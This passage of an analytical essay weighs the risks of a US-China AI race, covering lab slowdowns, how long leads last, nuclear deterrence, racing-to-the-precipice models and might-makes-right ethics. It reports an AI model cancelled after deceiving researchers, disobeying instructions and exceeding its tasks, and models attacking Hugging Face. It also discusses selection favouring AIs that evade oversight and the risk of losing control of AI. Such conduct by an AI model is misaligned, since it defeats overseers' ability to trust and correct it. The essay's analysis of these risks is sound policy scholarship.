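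During the same weeks, OpenAI cancelled the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI gave a milder public explanation, saying the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The cancellation delayed OpenAI by less than two months and avoided selling customers a product that exceeded its instructions.

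By its own account, Anthropic gave up more. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, quotes an October message in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. On 30 November, in a sequel to his September essay on slowing AI, he announced another delay. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

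Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. The real loss should be smaller because Anthropic's smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company also moved dozens of engineers from work on its models' abilities to work on safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

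### Did the companies that paused lose ground?

By early December 2026 there was little sign that governments or firms had held back. OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's newest Fable model by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work, at about a twentieth of the cost per task. OpenAI was describing its own product, however, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that the two scores did not cover quite the same tasks. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November and listed its shares ten days later, raising $81.3 billion. The shares rose on the day Amodei announced the delay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought.

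Google kept releasing models throughout. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four between mid-October and 18 November, and claims that the last ranks first on one index of coding ability. If Google has gained on the other two companies, the pauses may be part of the reason, but all three release models so often that the leader changes every few weeks anyway.

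The pauses were also small compared with the overall acceleration in AI development. In early November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an estimate that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. At double speed, a company that stops completely for six weeks still does as much in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to do in 92. We can therefore learn little from these cases about what would happen to a company that stopped for a year.

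It is also hard to know how much the firms held back. The Tech Trenches blogger, who suspects a marketing campaign, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. He does believe that something was delayed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. OpenAI has let in some outsiders. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, METR and Redwood Research, which test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

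Amodei (2026) thinks voluntary measures are not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out his principles for a law that would bind all the leading American developers. He wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. He also wants a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. Anthropic already waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next, and he would like Congress to require 60 to 90 days. If every wait delayed the next model by its full length, three 90-day waits would add up to nine months, about the whole American lead over China. The actual delay should be shorter, because people and older models could keep working during the waits.

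Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI responded within hours. They proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which regulators or companies could raise as safety methods improve, but did not say who would enforce it. OpenAI's researchers also want common rules for the whole industry because they fear that careful companies will otherwise lose to reckless ones. However, an agreement among competitors to slow down might be an illegal cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful, according to the Chinese edition of the same article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, sees no need for a slowdown. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a small AI video company, told his followers that Amodei had worried at length about controlling AI without considering how to control the officials who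 would regulate it.

Other critics want Amodei to go much further. He rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, answers that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower work, and the American lead is much shorter than that. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume and go as slowly as they could without losing.

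Lifland's plan resembles the one Fermi and Rabi put to Truman, in which the United States would refrain first and invite others to follow. It depends on having enough of a lead to find out safely whether they will. York calculated that the lead was large enough in 1950 because the United States had a stockpile of fission bombs that the Soviet Union could not match for years. Amodei estimates that the lead in AI is six to twelve months. That would allow a pause of a few months while the American and Chinese governments talked, provided the estimate is right and Chinese companies did not use the time to speed up.

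## Would a lead in AI be more decisive than earlier leads?

Amodei estimates that the United States leads China in AI by six to twelve months. A lead that short would have mattered little in most earlier contests. Germany took about three years to match HMS *Dreadnought*, and Britain gained no power over Germany in that time. Some people expect AI to be different because AI systems can do AI research. Each advance would then speed up the next, and a country a few months ahead might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it overpower all rivals.

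### A decade of progress in a year

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who has since started an investment fund focused on AI, made the best-known version of this case in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought companies could plausibly build AGI by 2027 and then run millions of copies of it as AI researchers. He expected these copies to make a decade of progress in AI methods within a year or less, which would lead to superintelligence. Writers on AI call this runaway process an intelligence explosion.

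He compared the result with the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with far more advanced weapons beat Iraq in a four-day ground war. He argued that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could produce an equally one-sided result. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his prediction that those who have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't."

A lead of a few months might matter much more once AI automates research. Suppose two countries follow the same path and one is six months ahead. If automated research runs ten times as fast as before, as in Aschenbrenner's decade of progress in a year, the leader makes five years' worth of progress at the old rate, rather than six months' worth, before its rival can automate research too. If research continues at the faster speed, the follower stays that far behind. If progress runs into a limit, the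 follower catches up six months after the leader reaches it. A leader that expected a limit would therefore have about six months to disarm or subdue its rival.

The evidence so far suggests a speedup well below ten times. If Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, as the November 2026 estimate suggests, a six-month lead would amount to a year of progress at the earlier pace, and some of that speed may come from extra staff and chips. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already be visible, because AI coding agents now do so much of the engineering at AI companies. They cite PostTrainBench, a test published in March 2026 in which AI agents had ten hours and one chip to turn a raw language model into a useful one. The best agent scored less than half as well as the companies' own finished versions, although one agent beat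 a company's version at a narrow task. Newer agents would probably do better.

The work that AI cannot speed up also limits how fast research can go. If AI agents did all the programming instantly, but experiments made up half the work and took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast. For research to go ten times as fast, no more than a tenth of the work could stay at its old pace.

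Aschenbrenner also claimed that a lead makes AI safer. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that a healthy lead "gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can "cash in" part of it to work on alignment during the intelligence explosion. A country two years ahead, unlike one only two months ahead, could stop for six months at the most dangerous moment and still be in front. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. This makes the dominance argument more attractive, because moving fast now would allow more caution later. In the inequality, a lead would reduce both *C*, the cost of advancing, and the chance that a rival comes to dominate.

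### How long would the lead last?

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that a lead in AI would last. They point out that AI has no finish line like the Moon landing, and that both countries will go on adding abilities after either one claims to have won. They argue that a country could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying its capacity for AI research or frightening it into permanent submission, and that officials who want this should say so in public.

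They also argue that knowledge about AI leaks so quickly that a leader's progress also speeds up its rivals. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Companies also copy one another by distillation, training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

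Arbel and Tokson's main example is OpenAI's o1, which the company released in September 2024. It was the first of the reasoning models, which use extra computing time to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI disclosed few details, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, which was what they most needed to know. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Arbel and Tokson think o1 even changed the contest in China's favour, because the American lead had rested mainly on having more chips and money, and o1 moved the competition towards clever methods, which Chinese laboratories could invent themselves.

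Other estimates of the lag are similar. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, the best of which are mostly open, had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

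All these figures measure the time between public releases. OpenAI had been working on its reasoning method well before it released o1, so its real lead was longer than four months. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might release nothing, and its rivals then couldn't distil its models or learn from a launch that a new approach works. They could still spy on the company. Arbel and Tokson think a true race would involve a lot of espionage, and that AI companies' data centres are easier to break into than the government sites that hold nuclear secrets.

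They acknowledge that leads have lasted for decades in two technologies, stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which manufacturers use to print the finest patterns on computer chips. Both depend on enormous investment and on manufacturing skills that people learn mostly on the job, while AI methods spread through papers, public products and researchers who change jobs.

The distinction is sound, but AI depends on those chips. If machines do the research, the number of researchers a country has depends on how many chips it can run. A lead in chips may last much longer than a lead in methods, and it would matter most in the situation Aschenbrenner describes. That makes lithography a more serious exception than Arbel and Tokson allow.

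They also doubt that self-improvement would run away. In AI, each equal step in performance has usually needed several times as much computing as the one before. They expect progress to depend eventually on factories and electricity, where China is strong. They write that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has, but the actual addition was about 430 gigawatts, roughly a third of the American total. The United States added about 50 gigawatts that year. These limits might slow runaway self-improvement without preventing it, and a few years' worth of progress could be enough to matter.

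### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Even a large lead in AI would not give a country control over a rival that could still destroy its cities. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that nuclear deterrents would probably survive advanced AI. To escape retaliation, the leading country would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

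A disarming attack would have to hit submarines, bombers, mobile launchers and hidden stores at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. To take invented numbers, if an attack had 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that they all worked would be only about 37 per cent. A very capable AI might improve each step, but the defender could add decoys, move its launchers at random and keep its command systems off any network. Missile defence has similar problems, since a country that feared its missiles would not get through could deliver a bomb in other ways. Russia, for example, has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defence.

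Economic growth from AI would not overcome nuclear deterrence either. Fearon points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States but is quite secure against invasion because of its weapons. He adds that the weaker side in a crisis between nuclear powers can still win by caring more, because the contest is one of brinkmanship.

A believer in superintelligence can always answer that it would find a way no one has thought of. Fearon calls this "Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He adds that if AI can do anything physics allows, racing for it makes little sense, because nobody could trust their own government with such power. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as germs were before modern medicine. They are right, but their point gives no reason to think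 a head start of a few months would be decisive.

Fearon's argument applies only to countries that have nuclear weapons or an ally that would use them on their behalf. He expects AI to make armies more effective against all other countries, and in disputes between nuclear powers over territory that neither considers vital. An AI lead might therefore let the United States or China dominate many smaller countries without giving either control over the other.

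### What racing does to safety

Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the leader using its lead for safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of when competitors would do so.

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which stands for its talent and resources, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

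A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards other teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and suppose that neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose the same *s*, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε. Winning when the rival would otherwise have won is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the cut brings a gain of ε × *s* × *e*. But the team was going to win half the time anyway, and those victories are now riskier, which costs it ε ÷ 2. It will go on cutting as long as

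*s* × *e* > ½.

When *e* is 1, both teams cut until *s* is 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. When *e* is 0.5, the left side can never exceed ½, so both keep full precautions and there is no disaster. With five teams and *e* at 1, each would cut *s* to 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80 per cent.

The risk also depends on what the teams know. For two teams, it is:

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster if *e* = 1 | Risk of disaster if *e* = 0.5 |
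|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 50 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Its own capability | 67 per cent | 56 per cent |
| Both capabilities | 67 per cent | 42 per cent |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by taking risks. When both capabilities are public, the team in front wins, but it has to cut its precautions far enough that the other doesn't try to pass it. To pass a leader with safety *s* and a lead of *D*, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which is then also roughly the value of winning to it. If it stays behind, it can expect *s* × (1 − *e*). The two are equal when

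*s* = *D* ÷ *e*,

so this is the most safety the leader can afford. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, leaving an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, it can take every precaution.

This is a simple version of Aschenbrenner's healthy lead, and the model supports him to that extent. But the formula also means that halving the enmity, *e*, allows as much extra safety as doubling the lead. An official who tells the public that a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction pushes *e* towards 1, and at 1 the leader needs twice the lead to be as safe as it would be at 0.5.

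*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a disaster affects every team equally in the model. The model also leaves out small accidents, which can harm the careless team more than its rivals. OpenAI lost weeks of training time in 2026 after its models attacked Hugging Face, so skimping on precautions also slowed it down.

In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the potential catastrophe is. A player that expects its rival to go ahead is exposed to the catastrophe even if it holds back, so the size of the catastrophe gives it little reason to wait.

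### A prize that defeats its purpose

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman grant the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage, and that states are well informed and want above all to survive. On those assumptions, they argue, China's leaders would see an American project as a threat to their country's existence and would have reason to attack or sabotage it before it was finished.

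According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States would avoid that danger in only three cases. China might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely because it needs vast data centres. Or China might expect to win, but only if the race was so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. Better security against spies would not remove the problem, because China would have more reason to attack if it could no longer keep up by stealing.

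Under the same assumptions, losing control of the technology would be worse. An AI that could defeat every army in the world could defeat the army of the state that built it. To be decisive, it would also have to arrive suddenly, since rivals could match or interrupt a slow advance. A sudden advance would leave the least time to work out how to control it. Even if the AI obeyed perfectly, the few officials or executives in charge of it would have as large an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so a country that raced to protect democracy might lose its own.

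Rendall and colleagues warn that in a race the United States might be overtaken, a war might start, or everyone might lose control of AI. They think a deliberate attack is less likely than Katzke and Futerman do. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another's data centres while they seem harmless. They worry more about a crisis over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips. Strength in AI is hard to measure, so both sides might enter such a crisis expecting to win.

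Whether mutual restraint is possible depends partly on what each state would gain by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to hold back too. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *q* be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is then the better choice when

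10 × *q* > 2 × *q* + 1 × (1 − *q*),

which is true whenever *q* is above one in nine. That seems far too easy. Their numbers make being left behind only slightly worse than a race between both, and people who want to race think it would be the worst thing that could happen. If being left behind counted as −20, a state should hold back only if it was more than 72 per cent sure of the other. Inspections would then have to provide most of that confidence.

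Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state would race despite the danger. In this example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, but that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it. If American leaders consider losing control and being dominated by China equally bad, they will go ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to 5 per cent would reverse the decision.

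They are optimistic about such an agreement because a project to build superintelligence would look different from ordinary uses of AI and would be hard to hide. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are so alike that inspectors would have to look at too many of a country's secrets. Both views may be right, since monitoring a handful of the largest training projects is a much smaller task than monitoring all military AI. Monitoring those projects would become harder if developers learned to train such systems on less equipment or across many small sites.

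### Selection among the machines

Competition between two countries might also favour AI systems at the expense of both countries. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes an argument about AI much like Schmookler's theory of competing societies. Natural selection needs variation among individuals, some resemblance between each generation and the next, and a difference in how fast the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions, because companies build many different ones, base new versions on old ones, and copy whatever sells.

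Hendrycks expects competition to move decisions from people to machines step by step. A company first checks everything its AI does. After months without a mistake, it stops checking because checking is slow, then gives the AI broader goals and more money to spend. Companies that refuse lose business to those that don't. An AI agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" will also tend to do better than one with the rule "don't break the law", because it has more options. Hendrycks calls the traits that spread this way selfish, meaning that they help a system spread at others' expense, even if it has no intentions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument with a less obvious example. An AI that helps people build cleverer but less understandable AI has already reduced human control, however helpful everyone finds it.

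But people do much of the selecting. Farmers have bred cattle to be docile for thousands of years, and customers don't want software that breaks the law on their behalf. OpenAI selected against the kind of trait Hendrycks fears when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, partly for exceeding its instructions. However, developers can select only for what they can observe. A system that only appears honest in tests will pass as easily as one that is honest, and a developer in a hurry will run fewer tests.

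Hendrycks expects many competing systems to improve gradually, rather than one suddenly taking over. His argument therefore applies best to the kind of contest Arbel and Tokson describe, in which rivals stay close and nobody wins outright. If Arbel and Tokson are right that no country can gain a lasting lead, AI competition has one less danger but will continue indefinitely.

### What the racers answer

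People who want to race reply that somebody will build these systems anyway, so a careful country should get there first. Vice President JD Vance warned, in a passage that Arbel and Tokson quote, that if America paused we might "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Amodei, who now wants slower development, argued in 2024 for a coalition of democracies that would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". The reply is reasonable if the rival will go ahead anyway and is less careful. But *Against racing to AGI* defines a country as racing when the wish to get there sooner drives most of what it does about AI. Such a country will avoid rules that slow it down, and may then lose much of the care that was supposed to make its victory safer.

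In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps defends speed on different grounds. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when no government knows what its rivals can do, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage, another contributor, answers that companies are already cutting corners because they are in a hurry. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, which competitors have good reason to avoid. Openness could also make the race more dangerous, since in Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams with an enmity of 1 become more reckless when they learn about each other's capabilities.

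A proponent can fairly point out that the critics' arguments do not all fit together. If Fearon is right that AI will not defeat nuclear deterrents, China would have no good reason to attack an American project, and one of the main dangers of racing disappears. Yet Arbel and Tokson warn of such an attack, even though they think any lead would be brief. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, offers a way to reconcile the two positions. Leaders act on what they believe, so they might start a war over a weapon that would never have worked. Official talk of "unchallenged" dominance could encourage the belief that it would work.

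The best reply is still that a leader can slow down when it matters. Anthropic's six-week delay in 2026 is a small example of a company giving up part of its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would do the same, because it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. The temptation to continue would also be greatest when slowing down mattered most. If an intelligence explosion made progress ten times as fast, a six-week pause would mean giving up more than a year of progress at today's pace, and the people in charge would have to accept that loss just when they thought victory was close.

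## Can winning, or the threat of a worse winner, override moral objections?

Even if leaders in technology do come to dominate, someone who thinks a particular technology is wrong can still ask why that should change her mind. A few writers have answered that success settles the matter, because whoever prevails was right or was at least following a law of nature. Most defenders of racing make the more practical argument that she would like the alternative winner even less.

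### The Athenians at Melos

People who believe that might makes right often look to the Athenians for support. In 416 BC, during their war with Sparta, the Athenians landed more than 3,000 soldiers on Melos, a small island that had stayed neutral until Athens plundered its land. Before attacking, they sent envoys to demand that Melos submit and pay tribute. Thucydides wrote up the talks as a dialogue in *The History of the Peloponnesian War*. He was an Athenian general in exile at the time, so he had to reconstruct or invent most of the words.

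The envoys first decline to claim any right to their empire. In Richard Crawley's translation, they say that right is "only in question between equals in power", and that otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". Another translation, *Melian Dialogue*, has "the standard of justice depends on the equality of power to compel". The envoys later add that men "rule wherever they can" by a law of their nature, and that the Melians would do the same if they had the power.

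The Athenian envoys treat justice as irrelevant when one side is much stronger, and they don't claim that Athens deserves to win. Their law of nature is a prediction that anyone in Athens's position would behave the same way, which they also use as an excuse. They tell the Melians that submitting is in their interest, but never that it is their duty.

The envoys have asked the Melians not to talk about justice, so the Melians reply that fairness is in Athens's interest too. They call the right to appeal to fairness "our common protection", and say Athens would need it if it ever fell. They also warn that every neutral city would see what had happened to Melos and become an enemy. The envoys answer that their subjects would see a neutral Melos as a sign of Athenian weakness, and that Athens fears those subjects more than it fears Sparta.

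The Melians chose to fight, trusting in the gods and in Spartan help, which never came, as the envoys had warned. Athens took the island that winter and killed or enslaved its people. Eleven years later Athens lost its fleet. The historian Xenophon wrote that nobody in the city slept the night the news arrived, because the Athenians expected the treatment they had given Melos. Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy Athens, but Sparta refused, saying that the city had once done Greece great service against Persia. Sparta may also have wanted Athens as a counterweight to Thebes. Even so, the Athenians survived partly because of the kind of moral appeal their envoys had refused to hear at Melos.

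### Social Darwinists

Herbert Spencer, the English philosopher who coined "survival of the fittest" in 1864, is usually condemned in histories of Social Darwinism. In *Social Statics* (1851) he opposed public relief for the poor, and described the starvation of the idle and the pushing aside of the weak as the work of "a large, far-seeing benevolence". But he valued this harsh process because he thought it would eventually produce happier people. He also thought that war between nations was no longer useful, and in old age he opposed the Boer War.

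William Graham Sumner, a sociologist at Yale, gave his readers a choice between "liberty, inequality, survival of the fittest" and "not-liberty, equality, survival of the unfittest". He came closer than Spencer to the strong claim when he wrote in *Folkways* (1906) that "nothing but might has ever made right". But in the same passage he applied this only to matters that force has already settled for good. People come to treat those results as right, he thought, and no other kind of right exists. He held that while people are still deciding what to do, the force behind a view has nothing to do with whether it is right. The dominance argument is advice about what to do next, so Sumner's rule would exclude it.

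Sumner also opposed the American conquest of the Philippines. In an 1899 lecture, *The Conquest of the United States by Spain*, he said his country had beaten Spain in war but was letting itself be "conquered by her on the field of ideas and policies". Schmookler later made the same point about the tribe that defends itself by becoming like its enemy.

Friedrich von Bernhardi, a retired German general, did make the claim that people often attribute to Spencer and Sumner. In *Germany and the Next War*, published in English in 1912, he called might the supreme right and wrote that "war gives a biologically just decision". After Germany lost the First World War, many German nationalists blamed traitors at home, and hardly any concluded that the Allies had deserved to win.

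### Godlike machines and the "will of the universe"

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher who tried to build artificial brains, applied evolutionary reasoning to machines in *The Artilect War* (2001). He predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", machines trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than people. He called supporters Cosmists and opponents Terrans, and wrote, "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist." He asked readers to imagine an alien visiting Earth three billion years ago and altering the bacteria so that they could never evolve into anything larger. People, including Beethoven, would never have existed. Larger creatures harmed a great many bacteria, but de Garis thought preventing them would have been a tragedy. He thought the same about never building artilects, even if they might wipe out humanity.

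De Garis was torn about this. He described himself as publicly a Terran, and said he wrote the book to give humanity a chance to stop the Cosmists. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and the thought that history might blame him for billions of deaths horrified him. His Cosmist argument rests on the value of what artilects could think and create, not on the idea that victory justifies the victor, so he would see nothing to celebrate if a stupid machine defeated humanity.

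The movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, relies more directly on natural law. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* appeared in July 2022 in the newsletter of "Beff Jezos", a pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. It begins with work by another physicist, Jeremy England, on how matter may rearrange itself to absorb and use up energy from its surroundings. The e/acc writers conclude that the universe favours matter that captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy, which is roughly disorder. They see life, intelligence and capitalism as successively better ways of doing this. They aim to follow the "will of the universe" (the quotation marks are theirs) and help the process accelerate. They profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so the intelligence that spreads to the stars need not be human.

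The writers first say that favoured matter turns free energy into entropy, but by the time they reach the will of the universe, civilisation turns it into "utility", which introduces a value judgement. A forest fire also turns free energy into entropy, and a nuclear war would do so very quickly, yet no accelerationist recommends either, so accelerationists must care about something else. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a defence posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that they care about consciousness. According to its writer, Jezos thinks a world with less consciousness would have less value, and so he would not welcome an AI that killed everyone. The notes also include the reassurance that conscious forms of higher intelligence would outcompete unconscious ones, but nobody has good evidence for that prediction.

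Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, brought similar ideas to many more readers. Marc Andreessen co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* points out that he had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle and linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders. He writes that societies, "like sharks, grow or die", and that technology and markets together make "natural selection work for us in the realm of ideas". He also adapts some lines from the *Futurist Manifesto* of 1909, in which the Italian poet Filippo Marinetti glorified war, but he directs the violence at "the forces of the unknown" instead of at other people. (Marinetti later helped to write the first Fascist manifesto, hence the headline Vice's *Major Tech Investor Calls Architect of Fascism a Saint in Unhinged Manifesto*.)

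Andreessen mostly defends technology by its benefits to people, such as cheaper goods, abundant energy and cures for disease. He also says he believes in "overcoming nature", which is nearly the opposite of following the will of the universe. His most extreme moral claim is that preventing an AI that would have saved lives is "a form of murder". Most people distinguish between killing someone and failing to save them. Andreessen ignores that distinction, but anyone who does so must also count the people whom an AI built in a hurry would kill, which again means weighing harms against each other.

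### From what wins to what is right

David Hume described the gap in this kind of reasoning in 1740, when he noticed that writers on morals moved without warning from saying what is the case to saying what ought to be. An "ought" expresses something new, he wrote, so the writer should explain where it came from. Hume's point was that facts alone can't produce a moral conclusion, though he didn't deny that they bear on morals. A reader made the same point in a comment below the e/acc notes. He imagined a doctor who says he could treat your mother's cancer but the universe wills otherwise, and who then explains at length how the nitrogen in her body will feed the soil.

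Thomas Huxley, the biologist who had defended Darwin, observed in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics* that "fittest" sounds like "best" but means only best suited to the conditions. If the northern hemisphere froze again, the fittest plants might be lichens. He agreed that people had evolved sympathy, but they had also evolved cruelty, so "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". He concluded that society makes moral progress by fighting the process that produced it. Critics, including the philosopher John Dewey, objected that people are part of nature and cannot fight it from outside. Huxley compared society to a garden, where everything is natural but weeds would soon take over if the gardener stopped work. The comparison answers Dewey fairly well, but it doesn't provide a reason to prefer some human traits to others.

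G. E. Moore gave the mistake its usual name, the naturalistic fallacy, in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Spencer had written that people call conduct good when it is "relatively more evolved". Moore replied that one can always ask whether more evolved conduct is good, and that the question would be pointless if the two phrases meant the same thing. (He suspected that Spencer didn't really equate the two, since elsewhere Spencer judged conduct by whether it brought pleasure.) Later philosophers pointed out that terms with different meanings can refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H2O" do, so goodness might still turn out to be success. But chemists had evidence that water is H2O, and someone who thinks that goodness is success would need evidence too, of which Melos provides little.

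Accelerationists seem to have another reply. The forum discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc* includes a complaint that when critics mention the naturalistic fallacy, e/acc supporters say it is pointless to fight the universe because you will lose. That would be a good reason not to waste effort on resistance, but not a reason to help, just as the fact that everyone dies eventually does not excuse murder.

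To get from "we will win" to "we were right", one needs an extra premise, and there are three plausible candidates.

The bluntest premise is that whatever prevails is right. It makes the inference from winning to being justified valid, but it also implies that Athens was right when it conquered Melos in 416 BC and wrong once it lost to Sparta in 404, and that Nazi Germany was right for as long as it held most of Europe.

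A more reasonable claim is that success is evidence of merit because competition tends to pick the better side. This is sometimes true. More than two and a half million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961, many more than moved the other way. Their movement was evidence about both countries because they were choosing where to live. Conquest involves no such choice, and even if the more decent of two societies won 60 per cent of the time, someone who knew only which side had won could be no more than 60 per cent confident that it was the better one. She could learn far more from how each society treated its people.

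The remaining candidate is de Garis's premise that greater intelligence is worth more than the people it might replace. He reported that lecture audiences split roughly evenly when he asked them to vote on building artilects, though people who attend such lectures are not a random sample. His premise might justify building artilects because of their intelligence, but that justification would apply whether or not anyone was racing to build them, so it doesn't support the claim that winners are right.

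### "If I don't, someone else will"

Someone who warns of a worse winner starts from the objector's own values and asks what her refusal would achieve, so the warning doesn't depend on any of these premises. Its simplest form is the replaceability argument, that an act is permissible because someone else would do it anyway.

In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams invented a chemist called George to test this kind of reasoning. George has a doctorate, poor health, young children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the post will go to a man with no scruples, who will probably do the work with more enthusiasm. Williams thought that a utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, would have to tell George to accept, and that this was probably the wrong answer. He argued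 that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. He also argued that George's opposition to these weapons is part of the life he has made, and that George would lose most of his character if he had to drop it whenever someone else's plans changed which choice had the best results.

Williams did not think integrity always came first. In a companion example, a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers but will free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it. A government facing a tyrant might say its position is more like Jim's than George's, since so many lives are at stake. But Jim can see the captain's men holding their guns, while a racing government acts on a forecast of what its rival will do years from now.

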